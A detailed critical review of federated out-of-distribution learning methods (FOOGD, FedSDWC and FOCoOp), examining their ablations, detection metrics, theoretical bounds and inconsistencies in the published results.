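The ablations remove one part of FOOGD at a time, always with FedAvg as the underlying method. These are the results for the most uneven split of CIFAR-10 and the most even split of CIFAR-100, in per cent:

| Variant | IN-C accuracy, CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | FPR95, CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | IN-C accuracy, CIFAR-100, α = 5 | FPR95, CIFAR-100, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
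| FedAvg with softmax detector | 65.44 | 83.41 | 56.72 | 72.68 |
| Score model on frozen FedAvg features | 65.44 | 51.27 | 56.72 | 68.04 |
| FOOGD without SM3D | 73.35 | 41.86 | 62.19 | 64.18 |
| FOOGD without SAG | 70.79 | 37.59 | 57.16 | 59.58 |
| Full FOOGD | 73.71 | 35.32 | 64.18 | 57.70 |

Training a score model on the features of a finished FedAvg classifier lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 32 points, compared with 48 for full FOOGD. At α = 0.5 and α = 5, it lowered FPR95 by 23 points, compared with 26 for full FOOGD. Liao and colleagues describe this variant as improving detection only slightly, which is true of CIFAR-100 at α = 0.5 and α = 5 but not of CIFAR-10. The result is useful for a federation that already has a working classifier, because it could add the detector without changing the classifier's predictions.

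SAG, the regulariser, mattered most for accuracy on CIFAR-100. Removing it lowered accuracy on brightened images at α = 5 by 7 points, from 64.18% to 57.16%, while FPR95 rose by less than 2 points. On CIFAR-10, removing it lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. Brightening the CIFAR-100 images lowered accuracy by less than 1 point with SAG and by 5 points without it, which is the clearest evidence that the regulariser works as intended.

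The effect of SM3D, the training method for the score model, is harder to judge. The paper says that removing it leaves no detection capability, but without it the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 was 41.86%, about half that of plain FedAvg, and the AUROC was 88.88%. This variant must still have had a score model, probably one trained on the denoising loss alone, because SAG cannot compute its discrepancy without one. In that case, the comparison shows that the MMD term lowers FPR95 by 2 to 7 points, but not that detection depends on it.

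Even without SAG, FOOGD was more accurate than FedAvg on ordinary images in all six CIFAR settings, by as much as 5.1 points on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1. In the published algorithm, the extractor stays fixed while the score model trains, so without SAG it minimises only the cross-entropy on the original images, as in ordinary FedAvg, and the accuracy should differ from FedAvg's only by random variation. Perhaps the score model's loss also changes the extractor in the actual code, or the training runs differed in some other way. Either way, most of FOOGD's accuracy gain over FedAvg on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 came from something other than SAG.

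The CIFAR-100 accuracies for full FOOGD at α = 0.5 also differ slightly between the main results and the ablation. The main results give 61.82% on ordinary images and 59.91% on brightened ones, while the ablation gives 62.19% and 60.25%. The lower pair matches the ablation's result without SM3D, so it may be a copying error. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

### Other corruptions and other unknown classes

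Brightness is a mild corruption. Over all 19 corruptions on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, FOOGD raised FedAvg's average accuracy from 52.63% to 59.00% and FedRoD's from 80.17% to 84.23%. These gains are close to those on brightened images, but the accuracies are much lower. On CIFAR-100, FedRoD with FOOGD averaged 58.67%, compared with 75.70% in the main results.

Other methods also come closer to FOOGD over the full set of 19 corruptions. FedLN, which has no augmentation or regulariser for covariate shift, averaged 58.08% on CIFAR-10, within a point of FedAvg with FOOGD, and did better on 7 of the 19. Among the personalised methods, FedICON averaged 83.17%, about a point below FedRoD with FOOGD. It led on fog, three kinds of blur, and contrast, where it reached 87.09% compared with 76.84% for FedRoD with FOOGD.

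SAG's augmentation varies the amplitudes of the waves that make up an image, so the regulariser should help most with blur and contrast and less with random noise. With FedAvg, the gains roughly followed this pattern, at 7.9 points for contrast, 6.4 for Gaussian blur and 5.3 for Gaussian noise. With FedRoD they did not, as accuracy rose by 7.8 points for Gaussian noise but only 1.2 for Gaussian blur. Accuracy on corrupted images improved, but these figures give only mixed support to the explanation that features have become insensitive to amplitudes.

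Detection results also varied between OUT datasets. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, these were the FPR95 values for the four datasets that the main results leave out:

| OUT dataset | FedAvg | FedAvg with FOOGD | FedRoD | FedRoD with FOOGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 62.10 | 37.55 | 43.40 | 36.17 |
| SVHN | 80.02 | 44.59 | 40.72 | 17.61 |
| LSUN-R | 62.01 | 44.16 | 41.80 | 41.46 |
| Textures | 80.53 | 28.60 | 53.24 | 19.46 |

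FedRoD with FOOGD had the lowest FPR95 of all the methods on each of them. On LSUN-R, however, its FPR95 was barely lower than plain FedRoD's, even though AUROC rose from 82.92% to 92.80%. FOOGD ranked more pairs of images correctly there, but about as many OUT images as before passed at the threshold a user would set.

House numbers, textures and scenes are quite different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. A harder test would use unknown classes that resemble the known ones, as Yu and colleagues did when they tested FOSTER on CIFAR-100 images.

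### How fair is the comparison of detectors?

The baselines detect OUT images by their maximum softmax probability, while FOOGD uses the norm of the score. When FOOGD beats FedICON, for example, the difference reflects both how each method trains its features and how it uses them to detect OUT images. A stronger detector might have improved FedICON's results without any change to its training.

The variant with frozen features separates these effects for FedAvg, because the softmax detector and the score model use the same network. In this variant, the score norm was clearly better than the softmax probability in all six CIFAR settings. But the softmax probability is the simplest detector, and the experiment does not compare the score norm with other detectors on those features.

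Liao and colleagues do compare four detectors for FedRoD with FOOGD on CIFAR-10. Besides the softmax probability and the score norm, they include the energy score and ASH, which simplifies the activations in a late layer of the network before computing a score. At α = 0.1, the results were:

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 47.96 | 80.95 |
| Energy | 61.90 | 85.55 |
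| ASH | 51.06 | 89.55 |
| Score norm | 32.99 | 91.76 |

The softmax results are almost identical to those of plain FedRoD, which had an FPR95 of 47.97% and an AUROC of 80.96%. They also match to within 0.01 points at the other values of α. Such a close match would be very unlikely if the softmax detector had used the network trained with FOOGD, whose accuracy was more than two points higher, so these figures probably come from the original FedRoD network. If so, the comparison again mixes the effects of the detector and the training. It is also unclear which network the energy score and ASH used.

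The ranking also depends on the measure. The paper calls the softmax probability the runner-up, which is correct for FPR95, but it was the worst of the four by AUROC. On that measure, ASH came within 2 to 3 points of the score norm at every value of α. ASH needs no second network, so a federation would have to decide whether the score norm's advantage justifies training and exchanging a score model.

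Some of the baselines may not have worked as intended. FedT3A, which adjusts the classifier to incoming test images, correctly classified 29.46% of ordinary TinyImageNet images but only 0.50% of brightened ones, the rate expected from random guessing among 200 classes. FedICON's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 89.06% at α = 0.1 and 87.20% at α = 5, but only 75.83% at an intermediate value. FOOGD's improvement over FedAvg and FedRoD, the methods it builds on, is therefore better evidence of its benefit than its lead over the other methods.

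### The PACS results do not match those of other papers

The simulated CIFAR and TinyImageNet clients differed only in their classes, and the same corruption affected all of them at test time. Only the PACS experiment gave clients different styles. Three clients each held one style, and an unseen client held the fourth. FOOGD raised average accuracy from 71.52% to 79.92% for FedAvg and from 75.39% to 83.53% for FedRoD. With FedAvg, about four-fifths of the gain came from cartoons, where accuracy rose from 62.58% to 89.32%. The experiment did not test detection.

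The figures for the individual styles are puzzling. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FedRD*, also tested FedAvg on PACS by leaving out one style at a time. These are the two sets of FedAvg accuracies, with one local pass per round for Wang and colleagues:

| Unseen style | Liao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Art paintings | 97.21 | 52.83 |
| Cartoons | 62.58 | 60.20 |
| Photographs | 91.00 | 83.23 |
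| Sketches | 35.28 | 71.37 |

Art paintings were the easiest style in one experiment and the hardest in the other. More local training does not explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues still had 55.52% on art paintings and 68.21% on sketches with ten local passes. Mislabelled columns would not explain it either, because none of Wang and colleagues' FedAvg accuracies is near 97%. A network pretrained on a large collection of photographs usually does much better on PACS, but Liao and colleagues state that they trained all models from scratch. An accuracy of 97% on a style that no client had seen is surprisingly high for a model trained that way.

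The PACS figures that Huang and colleagues report in FedSDWC for FedAvg with and without FOOGD are identical to those in the FOOGD paper in all four styles, so they are almost certainly copied and not from new runs. Until someone repeats the experiment, the PACS results are weak evidence that FOOGD helps at unseen clients.

### How many known images would the detector refuse?

The most important gap is that Liao and colleagues do not report how many IN-C images the detector would refuse, which matters for judging detection and generalisation together. This number can't be calculated from their other figures, because they measure IN-C accuracy without the detector and FPR95 without IN-C images.

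Suppose the hospitals use FedRoD with FOOGD, and its accuracy on images from the new scanner matches the 92.74% measured on brightened photographs. Let r be the share of these images that the detector rejects. The share that receives a correct diagnosis is at least 92.74% − r, which is the result if the classifier would have got every rejected image right. It is at most the smaller of 92.74% and 100% − r.

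If the detector refuses 5% of the new scanner's images, as it does for the old scanner, between 87.7% and 92.7% of all the new scanner's images receive a correct diagnosis. If it refuses 40%, the range is 52.7% to 60%. The IN-C accuracy and the FPR95 would be the same in both cases, and a detector that refused every image from the new scanner would also be consistent with the published results.

There is reason to expect a low refusal rate, because SAG trains the extractor to place altered images where the originals lie, and the score norm is usually small there. In Liao and colleagues' two-dimensional feature maps for CIFAR-10 with α = 5, the IN-C images also lie closer to the IN images with FOOGD than with other methods. However, such maps distort distances and do not show the detector's threshold.

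The plots of the detection scores suggest the opposite. The paper describes the peaks for IN, IN-C and OUT images as "more separable" with FOOGD and counts this as a success. A detector should separate OUT images from the other two, but if IN-C images also form their own peak, with larger norms than IN images, a threshold that accepts 95% of IN images will accept fewer than 95% of IN-C images. The hospital would then lose correct diagnoses on images rejected because they came from the new scanner.

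The detector, its threshold and the IN-C images were all available, so counting the refusals would have required no new training. Running the detector on those images would have shown how much of the accuracy gain remains when both parts of FOOGD work together.

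## FedSDWC: using the features that invariance methods discard

FOOGD's regulariser trains the extractor to ignore changes in appearance. FedSDWC (federated synergistic dual-representation weak causal learning) instead keeps the features that reflect these changes and limits how much they can affect the prediction. Huang and colleagues released it in November 2025 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026.

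### The objection to strict invariance

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with cats and dogs. The clients' photographs show dogs on grass and cats on snow. Once in use, the model is also given photographs of dogs on snow and cats on grass, which are IN-C data, and of cows and horses, which are OUT.

Many invariance methods look for a feature map Φ such that

E[Y | Φ(X) = v]

is the same at every client, where Y is the label and v is a value of the features. The shape of a dog passes this test, because an animal with that shape is a dog everywhere. The background fails if another client has its dogs on snow. A strict method therefore keeps the shape and discards the background.

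Huang and colleagues doubt that any feature map can perfectly separate the features of an object from those of its background. Some of a dog's fur texture, for example, might end up among the features that describe the grass, and discarding those features would then lose information about the dog. Liao and colleagues also argued that strict invariance loses vital information, which is one reason FOOGD aligns distributions of features rather than individual images.

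But features that vary between clients help only if their relation to the class stays roughly the same across clients. A model that has learned to associate grass with dogs will be less accurate for a client whose images show cats on grass.

### Shape, background and the weak link

FedSDWC splits the features of an image x into an invariant part x_s and a variant part x_z. It assumes that x_s comes from a hidden factor s, the meaning of the image (such as the animal's shape), and that x_z comes from a hidden factor z, which covers the rest (such as the background). In FOOGD, z stood for the whole feature vector. FedSDWC also assumes a third hidden factor, c. To generate an image, the model draws c and z independently, and then draws s from a distribution that depends on both. Next it draws x_s given s and x_z given z, and finally x given x_s and x_z. The label y depends on x_s and c.

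Huang and colleagues let z influence s weakly, to recover information about the animal that has leaked into x_z. If the split were perfect, the background would contain no such information and this influence would be unnecessary. They keep it weak so that the snow does not determine the label.

To train this model directly, a client would have to add up the probability of each image and label over all possible values of the hidden factors, which is infeasible. FedSDWC instead trains additional networks to guess the factors, and maximises the evidence lower bound,

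log p(x, y) ≥ E[ log p(x, y, hidden) − log q(hidden) ],

where q is the distribution of the guesses and E averages over them. Suppose the only hidden factor is the background, grass and snow are equally common, and an image has a density of 0.08 on grass and 0.02 on snow. Its overall density is 0.05, with a logarithm of −3.00. A guess of 50% for each background gives a bound of −3.22. The correct guess, 80% grass, gives −3.00. Maximising the bound thus improves the guesses and the model of the images together.

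Huang and colleagues rearrange the bound so that one term is the usual cross-entropy for the label. The other term rewards hidden factors that explain the image well and are plausible under the model.

### Limiting the influence of the background

A second loss keeps the link weak. The client adds Gaussian noise ε of strength ρ to the variant features and compares the predictions before and after:

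KL( q(y | x_s, x_z) ‖ q(y | x_s, x_z + ρε) ).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. (The paper writes ρ as α, which is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter.) If the noise changes a prediction from 90% cat to 85% cat, the loss is 0.011, compared with 0.226 if the prediction falls to 60% cat.

A classifier with two inputs shows how this could help with both goals. Let the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" be

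shape + b · background,

where the shape is 2 for a dog, −2 for a cat and 0 for a cow, and the background is 1 for grass and −1 for snow. These are the probabilities of "dog" for three values of b:

| Image | b = 3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass (IN) | 99% | 92% | 88% |
| Dog on snow (IN-C) | 27% | 82% | 88% |
| Cow on grass (OUT) | 95% | 62% | 50% |

With b = 3, the classifier mistakes the dog on snow for a cat and is more confident about the cow than about that dog, so a detector based on the top probability would reject the dog before the cow. With b = 0.5, the classifier gets both dogs right, and a detector with a threshold of 70% rejects only the cow.

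For weak noise, the consistency loss is about p(1 − p) · b²ρ²/2, where p is the probability of "dog", so it pushes b towards zero. If the training dogs all stand on grass, the cross-entropy pushes b away from zero. The balance depends on ρ, which the paper's training details do not specify. In this example b = 0 would be best, because the background contains no information about the animal. A small positive b can be better if x_z also contains fur texture, but the consistency loss suppresses fur and grass alike.

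The loss also acts only on x_z. If the extractor places the grass in x_s, the classifier can rely on it without penalty. A client whose dogs all stand on grass has little in its own data to prevent this, so the split has to come from the assumed structure of the model, the image augmentation and the differences between clients.

The published formulas don't make clear how noise in x_z could change the prediction. In them, the network that estimates s takes only x_s as input, and the label depends on x_s and c. If c comes from s, as in the paper's description of its causal graph, the noise could never change the prediction and the loss would always be zero. The same description also lets z influence the estimate of s, which would make the loss work as intended.

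In each batch, a client applies the same Fourier augmentation as FOOGD and minimises both losses on the augmented images. The server merges the client models with FedAvg. FedSDWC applies the cross-entropy to augmented images, which FOOGD's published loss does not, so it directly penalises the classifier for labelling an augmented cat "dog".

### What the generalisation bound says

Huang and colleagues bound the average difference between the merged model's prediction and the best possible prediction in a new environment. The difference is at most

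σ² · E[ ‖∇ Σₖ wₖ log (pₖ / p̃)‖ · ‖J‖ · ‖∇h‖ ],

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the images, pₖ is the density of the factors c and z at client k, p̃ is their density in the new environment, and wₖ is the client's weight. J describes how quickly the factors change as the image changes, and h turns the factors into the expected label. The bound is small if the images determine their factors almost exactly or if the new environment resembles the clients.

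Suppose a single factor follows N(−1, 1) at one client and N(1, 1) at another client of equal size, and J = 1. The average of the two scores at a value v is −v. If the factor follows N(2, 1) in the new environment, the score there is 2 − v, so the gradient term is 2 everywhere. With σ² = 0.01, the prediction can be off by at most 0.02 times the slope of h. With σ² = 1, the limit is 2 times the slope, which may be too loose to constrain a probability between 0 and 1.

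The proof needs several assumptions:

- An image is f(c, z) plus independent noise, and f is bijective, so that each noise-free image corresponds to exactly one pair of factors.
- The function h is injective, so different factors always give different label probabilities.
- All clients and the new environment share f and h, which must also be smooth.

Photographs fit these assumptions poorly. A cat and a dog hidden behind the same snowdrift give the same picture, so f is not bijective. If h were injective, moving a dog from grass to snow would have to change its label probabilities, which contradicts the purpose of separating shape from background.

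The two conditions also conflict for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a smooth bijection with a smooth inverse would need 3,072 factors. But ten class probabilities that sum to 1 have only nine degrees of freedom, so a continuous injective h allows at most nine factors. The derivation of the bound never uses the injectivity of h, so dropping that condition would remove the conflict.

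Huang and colleagues also assume that clients differ only in p(z). Under that assumption, the proportion of dogs among pictures on grass would be the same everywhere, but in their own example it falls from 100% to 0%. The theorem is a little more flexible because it also lets the distribution of c vary.

The corruptions in the experiments also fit the proof's assumptions poorly. Stronger noise at test time changes the noise distribution, which the proof treats as shared. Blur would have to count as a new value of z, and if no client has blurred images, the gradient term can become very large. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that regions no client covers can make the bound grow without limit.

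The proof drops terms of order σ³, so the result holds only approximately and for weak noise. It also approximates the merged model's prediction as a fixed weighted average of the clients' predictions, whereas FedAvg averages parameters. FOOGD's error bound has a similar flaw. The theorem does not cover detection.

### How FedSDWC recognises unknown classes

According to the appendix by Huang and colleagues, FedSDWC detects out-of-distribution images by their maximum softmax probability, the baseline from 2016. It could in principle instead reject images that are improbable under its model of how images arise. The appendix is the only evidence of which detector was used, because Huang and colleagues refer to open-source code for further details but give no address for it.

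Any improvement in detection must therefore come from training that makes the classifier less confident on unknown classes, as with the cow on grass. The causal model does not help detect an unknown animal shaped like a dog. The softmax detector may also refuse IN-C images that are hard to recognise, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues count these refusals.

The detection term in FedSDWC's formal objective has the wrong sign, so minimising the objective as printed would reward the detector for accepting unknown classes. This is probably a misprint, and it does not affect training, which uses no OUT images.

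### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments follow FOOGD's setup and use the same datasets. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, FedSDWC averaged 86.50% accuracy over ordinary images and 19 types of corruption. FedICON was second, with 83.46%. FedSDWC was the most accurate method in 16 of the 20 conditions. The exceptions were contrast, impulse noise, frosted glass and spatter. On contrast, it reached 81.48%, compared with FedICON's 87.09%.

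With cropped LSUN scenes as OUT data, FedSDWC had an FPR95 of 32.61% and an AUROC of 88.82%. FedICON, with the same detector, had 48.22% and 81.28%. FedSDWC had the highest AUROC in the comparison on all five OUT datasets and the lowest FPR95 on four. The exception was house numbers, where FedICON's FPR95 was slightly lower (34.94% against 35.46%).

FedSDWC was more accurate on ordinary images at α = 0.1 (94.37%) than at α = 5 (91.15%), which is unexpected because the published algorithm trains a single shared model. FedRoD's personal classifiers showed the same pattern, but FedAvg did not. Perhaps Huang and colleagues tested each client's own copy of the model after local training. If so, the fair comparison is with personalised methods.

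### Does FedSDWC beat FOOGD?

The accuracy comparison includes FOOGD only in its weaker FedAvg version, which averaged 59.80%. The CIFAR-10 detection comparison leaves FOOGD out. Liao and colleagues had already published results for FOOGD with FedRoD in the same setting. These are the detection figures for CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, in per cent:

| OUT dataset | FPR95, FedSDWC | FPR95, FedRoD with FOOGD | AUROC, FedSDWC | AUROC, FedRoD with FOOGD |
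|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-C | 32.61 | 32.99 | 88.82 | 91.76 |
| LSUN-R | 36.69 | 41.46 | 87.70 | 92.80 |
| Textures | 37.20 | 19.46 | 87.86 | 93.39 |
| SVHN | 35.46 | 17.61 | 88.08 | 94.56 |
| iSUN | 36.22 | 36.17 | 87.89 | 88.69 |

FOOGD has the higher AUROC on all five datasets. FPR95 is nearly equal on LSUN-C and iSUN, and FedSDWC's is better on LSUN-R, but FOOGD misses about half as many texture and house-number images as FedSDWC. FedSDWC is therefore not the best detector here, although it beats the other methods that use the softmax probability.

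FedSDWC still leads in accuracy on CIFAR-10, but by a smaller margin. Over the same 20 conditions, FedRoD with FOOGD averages 84.69%, 1.8 points lower. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1, FedSDWC also leads by 1.8 points, with 61.43% against 59.63%. The abstract reports larger leads, 3.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.11 on CIFAR-100, over FedICON, which it calls the next best baseline. FedICON was not the next best on CIFAR-100 even in the paper's own comparison, where it averaged 53.32% and FOSTER averaged 54.15%.

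The picture is mixed in the other settings, where IN-C again means brightened images:

| Dataset | IN-C accuracy, FedSDWC | IN-C accuracy, FedRoD with FOOGD | AUROC, FedSDWC | AUROC, FedRoD with FOOGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 91.08 | 90.16 | 90.85 | 94.19 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 5 | 91.75 | 88.62 | 91.32 | 96.25 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | 63.68 | 68.23 | 79.80 | 89.59 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 5 | 66.82 | 62.56 | 79.45 | 80.47 |
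| TinyImageNet | 19.81 | 37.26 | 96.77 | 89.31 |

On TinyImageNet, FedSDWC had a higher AUROC than either version of FOOGD but was much less accurate. Huang and colleagues report that FedSDWC had the best accuracy on this dataset, but their comparison leaves out FOOGD, FOSTER, FedTHE and FedICON. Liao and colleagues report higher accuracies for all four on brightened images. The CIFAR-10 detection results at α = 0.5 and α = 5 also leave out FedATOL, whose AUROCs of 93.48% and 95.25% were higher than FedSDWC's.

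Most of the baseline results seem to come from the FOOGD paper rather than new runs. In the CIFAR-10 detection comparison at α = 0.1, all 70 figures for the seven methods that appear in both papers match to two decimal places. Both papers also give FedT3A the same implausible 0.50% on brightened TinyImageNet images. Reusing published results is common, but the methods may have been trained under different conditions. For example, Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, while Liao and colleagues trained FedAvg with 0.1. Huang and colleagues also don't report variation between seeds. FOOGD's standard deviation on these CIFAR-10 accuracies was around half a point, so a lead of 1.8 points is probably more than chance, but it could still come from the training setup.

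The two methods can be combined. A federation could train FOOGD's score model on the features of an already trained FedSDWC classifier, as Liao and colleagues did with a FedAvg classifier. That would show whether FedSDWC's weaker detection comes from its features or from its simple detector.

### How much the weak link contributes

Huang and colleagues also trained FedSDWC without any link from z to s and with a strong one. These are the results on CIFAR-10, as FPR95 / AUROC:

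| OUT dataset | No link | Strong link | Weak link |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-C | 39.71 / 86.06 | 37.43 / 86.12 | 32.61 / 88.82 |
| LSUN-R | 46.35 / 83.10 | 43.14 / 83.54 | 36.69 / 87.70 |
| Textures | 44.83 / 88.15 | 34.02 / 88.66 | 37.20 / 87.86 |
| SVHN | 37.34 / 86.42 | 36.75 / 87.34 | 35.46 / 88.08 |
| iSUN | 52.92 / 83.31 | 48.42 / 83.69 | 36.22 / 87.89 |

The weak link was best on four datasets, although the paper describes it as best on all of them. On textures, the strong link was better on both measures, and even the version without a link had a slightly higher AUROC. One possible reason is that a texture photograph contains no animal shape, so the features that the weak link suppresses may be the most useful for recognising it as unknown. On average, the weak link still lowered FPR95 by 8.6 points compared with no link and by 4.3 points compared with a strong one.

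FedSDWC keeps much of its advantage without the link. Its FPR95 on LSUN-C is then 39.71%, compared with 83.41% for FedAvg and 48.22% for FedICON. For accuracy, Huang and colleagues show only training curves, in which the three versions do about equally well on ordinary images and the version with the weak link does best on shifted ones. They do not test FedSDWC without the augmentation, or FedAvg with it. Training an ordinary classifier on labelled, augmented images might produce a good part of the accuracy gain without any causal model.

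## FOCoOp: tuning prompts of a pretrained vision-language model across clients

*FOCoOp* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a network that already links images with text and leaves it unchanged. The clients learn only prompts, which are short inputs to the network's text side, whereas FOOGD and FedSDWC train whole networks on the clients' images. FOCoOp shares several authors with FOOGD.

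### How CLIP matches images with text

The pretrained network is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Its developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, according to *Replication Study* (2026), so that an image and its text get similar vectors. As *FedIA* (2026) describes, CLIP can classify images without further training. The user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a [CLASS]", and the text encoder turns each resulting phrase into a vector. CLIP picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. This similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

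A softmax turns the similarities s(c) into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(s(c)/τ) / Σ exp(s(j)/τ).

A small τ turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Suppose an X-ray has a similarity of 0.30 to the text for pneumonia, 0.27 to the text for tuberculosis and 0.22 to the text for each of the other two labels. With τ = 0.01, pneumonia gets a probability of 95% and tuberculosis 5%.

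The template's wording affects these similarities, so prompt tuning learns that wording from data. CoOp, introduced in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021), replaces the words around the class name with vectors of the same size as word embeddings. It trains these vectors with cross-entropy while keeping both encoders fixed. All classes can share one set of vectors, or each class can have its own.

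Most federated work on pretrained vision-language models freezes CLIP and trains a few added parameters, as *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* (2026) notes. A FOCoOp prompt consists of 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, 8,192 in total. On CIFAR-100, a client exchanges 200 prompts with the server, or about 1.6 million numbers, while CLIP has roughly 150 million parameters. Every client still has to store CLIP and run it during training.

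*Replication Study* also points out that CoOp's prompts fit the training classes and work poorly on others. In a federation, a client may have only a few of the known classes.

### Three sets of prompts

FOCoOp uses three sets of prompts. The clients and the server exchange the global prompts, one for each known class. Each client also has one local prompt per class, which it does not share. The third set has 100 OUT prompts, which should match none of the known classes.

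To classify an image, the client blends the first two sets:

prompt for class c = (1 − ρ) · local + ρ · global.

Liao and colleagues report that ρ = 2 works best, but they tested values from 0 to 0.8. The 2 is probably a misprint for 0.2, which would make the blend four-fifths local.

The OUT prompts also need class names. FOCoOp takes candidates from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and keeps the names whose text vectors are least similar to those of the known classes. For the five hospitals, this rule would rank "accordion" above "fungal infection". Training then changes the vectors around the names.

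### How a client trains its prompts

Let S(c) = exp(s(c)/τ) be the score of an image for its correct class c. Let K be the sum of its scores over all known classes and O the sum over the OUT prompts. The client minimises

−log [ S(c) / (K + O) ] − log [ K / (K + O) ].

The first term separates the classes, and the second separates known classes from OUT prompts. For a pneumonia X-ray with S(c) = 6, K = 8 and O = 2, the loss is 0.73. Halving O lowers it to 0.52, because O appears in both terms. Halving the scores of the three wrong labels lowers it only to 0.66, because this also reduces K, which increases the second term.

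Every training image belongs to a known class, so an OUT prompt has no examples of unknown classes to learn from. It instead learns what the client's images do not look like.

FOCoOp uses eight training images per class, so prompts can easily fit them too closely. To counter this, the client trains against worst-case versions of its prompts. It adds random noise to the global prompts and takes several gradient steps that raise the loss, minus a penalty for moving away from the originals. It does the same for the OUT prompts and then updates its prompts to lower the loss under these perturbations. (The paper's formula for the perturbed prompts asks for a minimum, but its algorithm climbs towards a higher loss, as a worst case requires.)

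The penalty comes from a limit on the optimal-transport distance, the lowest average cost of moving one set of prompts onto another. If the cheapest way to match two pairs of prompts moves one by 1 and the other by 3, the distance is 2. For OUT prompts, the client uses an unbalanced version that also lets some prompts count more than others, at a cost. This leads to a loss of the form

λ · log E[ exp(L / λ) ],

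where L is the loss after subtracting the movement penalties, and λ controls how much the worst cases dominate. If two perturbed versions have L = 1 and L = 3, their ordinary average is 2, but this formula with λ = 1 gives 2.43.

FOCoOp perturbs prompts, whereas a new scanner changes images. Since the loss depends only on similarities between prompts and images, moving a class's prompt can have much the same effect as moving all of that class's images in the opposite direction. But FOCoOp does not constrain the perturbation to resemble the changes that scanners produce, and it has no counterpart to the image augmentation in FOOGD and FedSDWC.

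### When one client's OUT prompt describes another's class

Suppose all vectors lie in a plane, with hospital A's pneumonia images at 0° and hospital B's tuberculosis images at 90°. Training at A pushes its OUT prompts away from 0°, and one of them ends up at 80°. Its similarity to A's images is then only 0.17, which lowers A's loss, but its similarity to B's images is 0.98.

Hospital A has learned to treat tuberculosis as unknown, although the federation has a label for it. If hospital B received A's OUT prompt, that prompt would compete with B's own tuberculosis prompt. With τ = 0.1, A's OUT prompt would get 46% of the combined score even for an image that matched the tuberculosis prompt perfectly.

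### How the server corrects the prompts

The server first averages the global prompts class by class, weighting each client by its number of images of that class, so a class held by only one client keeps that client's prompt. The server then compares the global prompts with the OUT prompts from all clients, using semi-unbalanced optimal transport. Each global prompt sends the same total mass to the OUT prompts, with a penalty that increases with distance. The OUT prompts may receive unequal shares of the mass, but this is also penalised.

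For example, suppose two global prompts lie at 0 and 4 on a line, two OUT prompts lie at 3.5 and 10, and the cost is the squared distance. Ordinary optimal transport must send half the weight to the OUT prompt at 10. With a penalty strength of 10, the semi-unbalanced version sends only 3% there and 97% to the prompt at 3.5. The server therefore treats the prompt at 3.5 as probably describing a known class.

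It blends the OUT prompts that received the most weight into the global prompts they match. It sends the OUT prompts that received the least weight back to the clients as the new OUT prompts. In the two-hospital example, A's prompt at 80° would help correct the global prompt for tuberculosis and would no longer act as an OUT prompt.

The solver in the appendix does not match this description. It gives every OUT prompt the same fixed weight and lets the weights of the global prompts vary, so the server could not rank the OUT prompts. The experiments presumably used the version described in the main text.

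Two design choices are open to question even in that version. A's OUT prompt contains no information from tuberculosis images, so it is unclear why blending it in should improve the tuberculosis prompt. The server also measures distances between prompts, which are inputs to the text encoder, but CLIP compares images with the encoder's outputs, and prompts that are close together can produce quite different outputs.

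Unknown classes that resemble known ones are a harder problem. An OUT prompt near pneumonia could describe another hospital's pneumonia patients or a fungal infection that looks like pneumonia. The server cannot distinguish these cases and removes the prompt in both. This removal, together with the choice of distant names from WordNet, favours OUT prompts for things unlike any known class.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

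Liao and colleagues compared FOCoOp with seven other ways of tuning prompts for the same CLIP model: four federated methods and three centralised detection methods adapted to federated training. The IN-C images were brightened, as before, and the OUT images were photographs of textures. The detection score was maximum concept matching, the largest softmax probability computed from CLIP's similarities.

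In the main CIFAR-100 experiment, ten clients held separate classes. FOCoOp had an FPR95 of 19.50% and an accuracy on IN-C images of 91.47%. PromptFolio, which also combines global and local prompts, had 44.26% and 89.60%. FedOTP came closest in detection, with an FPR95 of 38.22%. These are FOCoOp's results in other CIFAR-100 settings, with the best rival figure for each measure:

| Setting | IN-C accuracy, FOCoOp | IN-C accuracy, best rival | FPR95, FOCoOp | FPR95, best rival |
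|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clients, separate classes | 91.47 | 89.60 | 19.50 | 38.22 |
| 10 clients, α = 0.1 | 78.52 | 77.61 | 46.56 | 60.72 |
| 10 clients, α = 0.5 | 73.59 | 72.85 | 54.26 | 68.72 |
| 10 clients, α = 5 | 73.59 | 71.37 | 51.02 | 72.72 |
| 100 clients, overlapping classes | 82.23 | 81.70 | 24.00 | 51.05 |
| ResNet50 encoder, separate classes | 55.92 | 50.98 | 28.83 | 50.14 |

Detection improved substantially everywhere, but accuracy often improved by less than one point. The low FPR95 of 19.50% depends on the split. At α = 0.1, FOCoOp accepted more than twice as many texture images as in-distribution. The task is probably easier when clients hold separate classes, because each client's local prompts have to deal with only a few classes.

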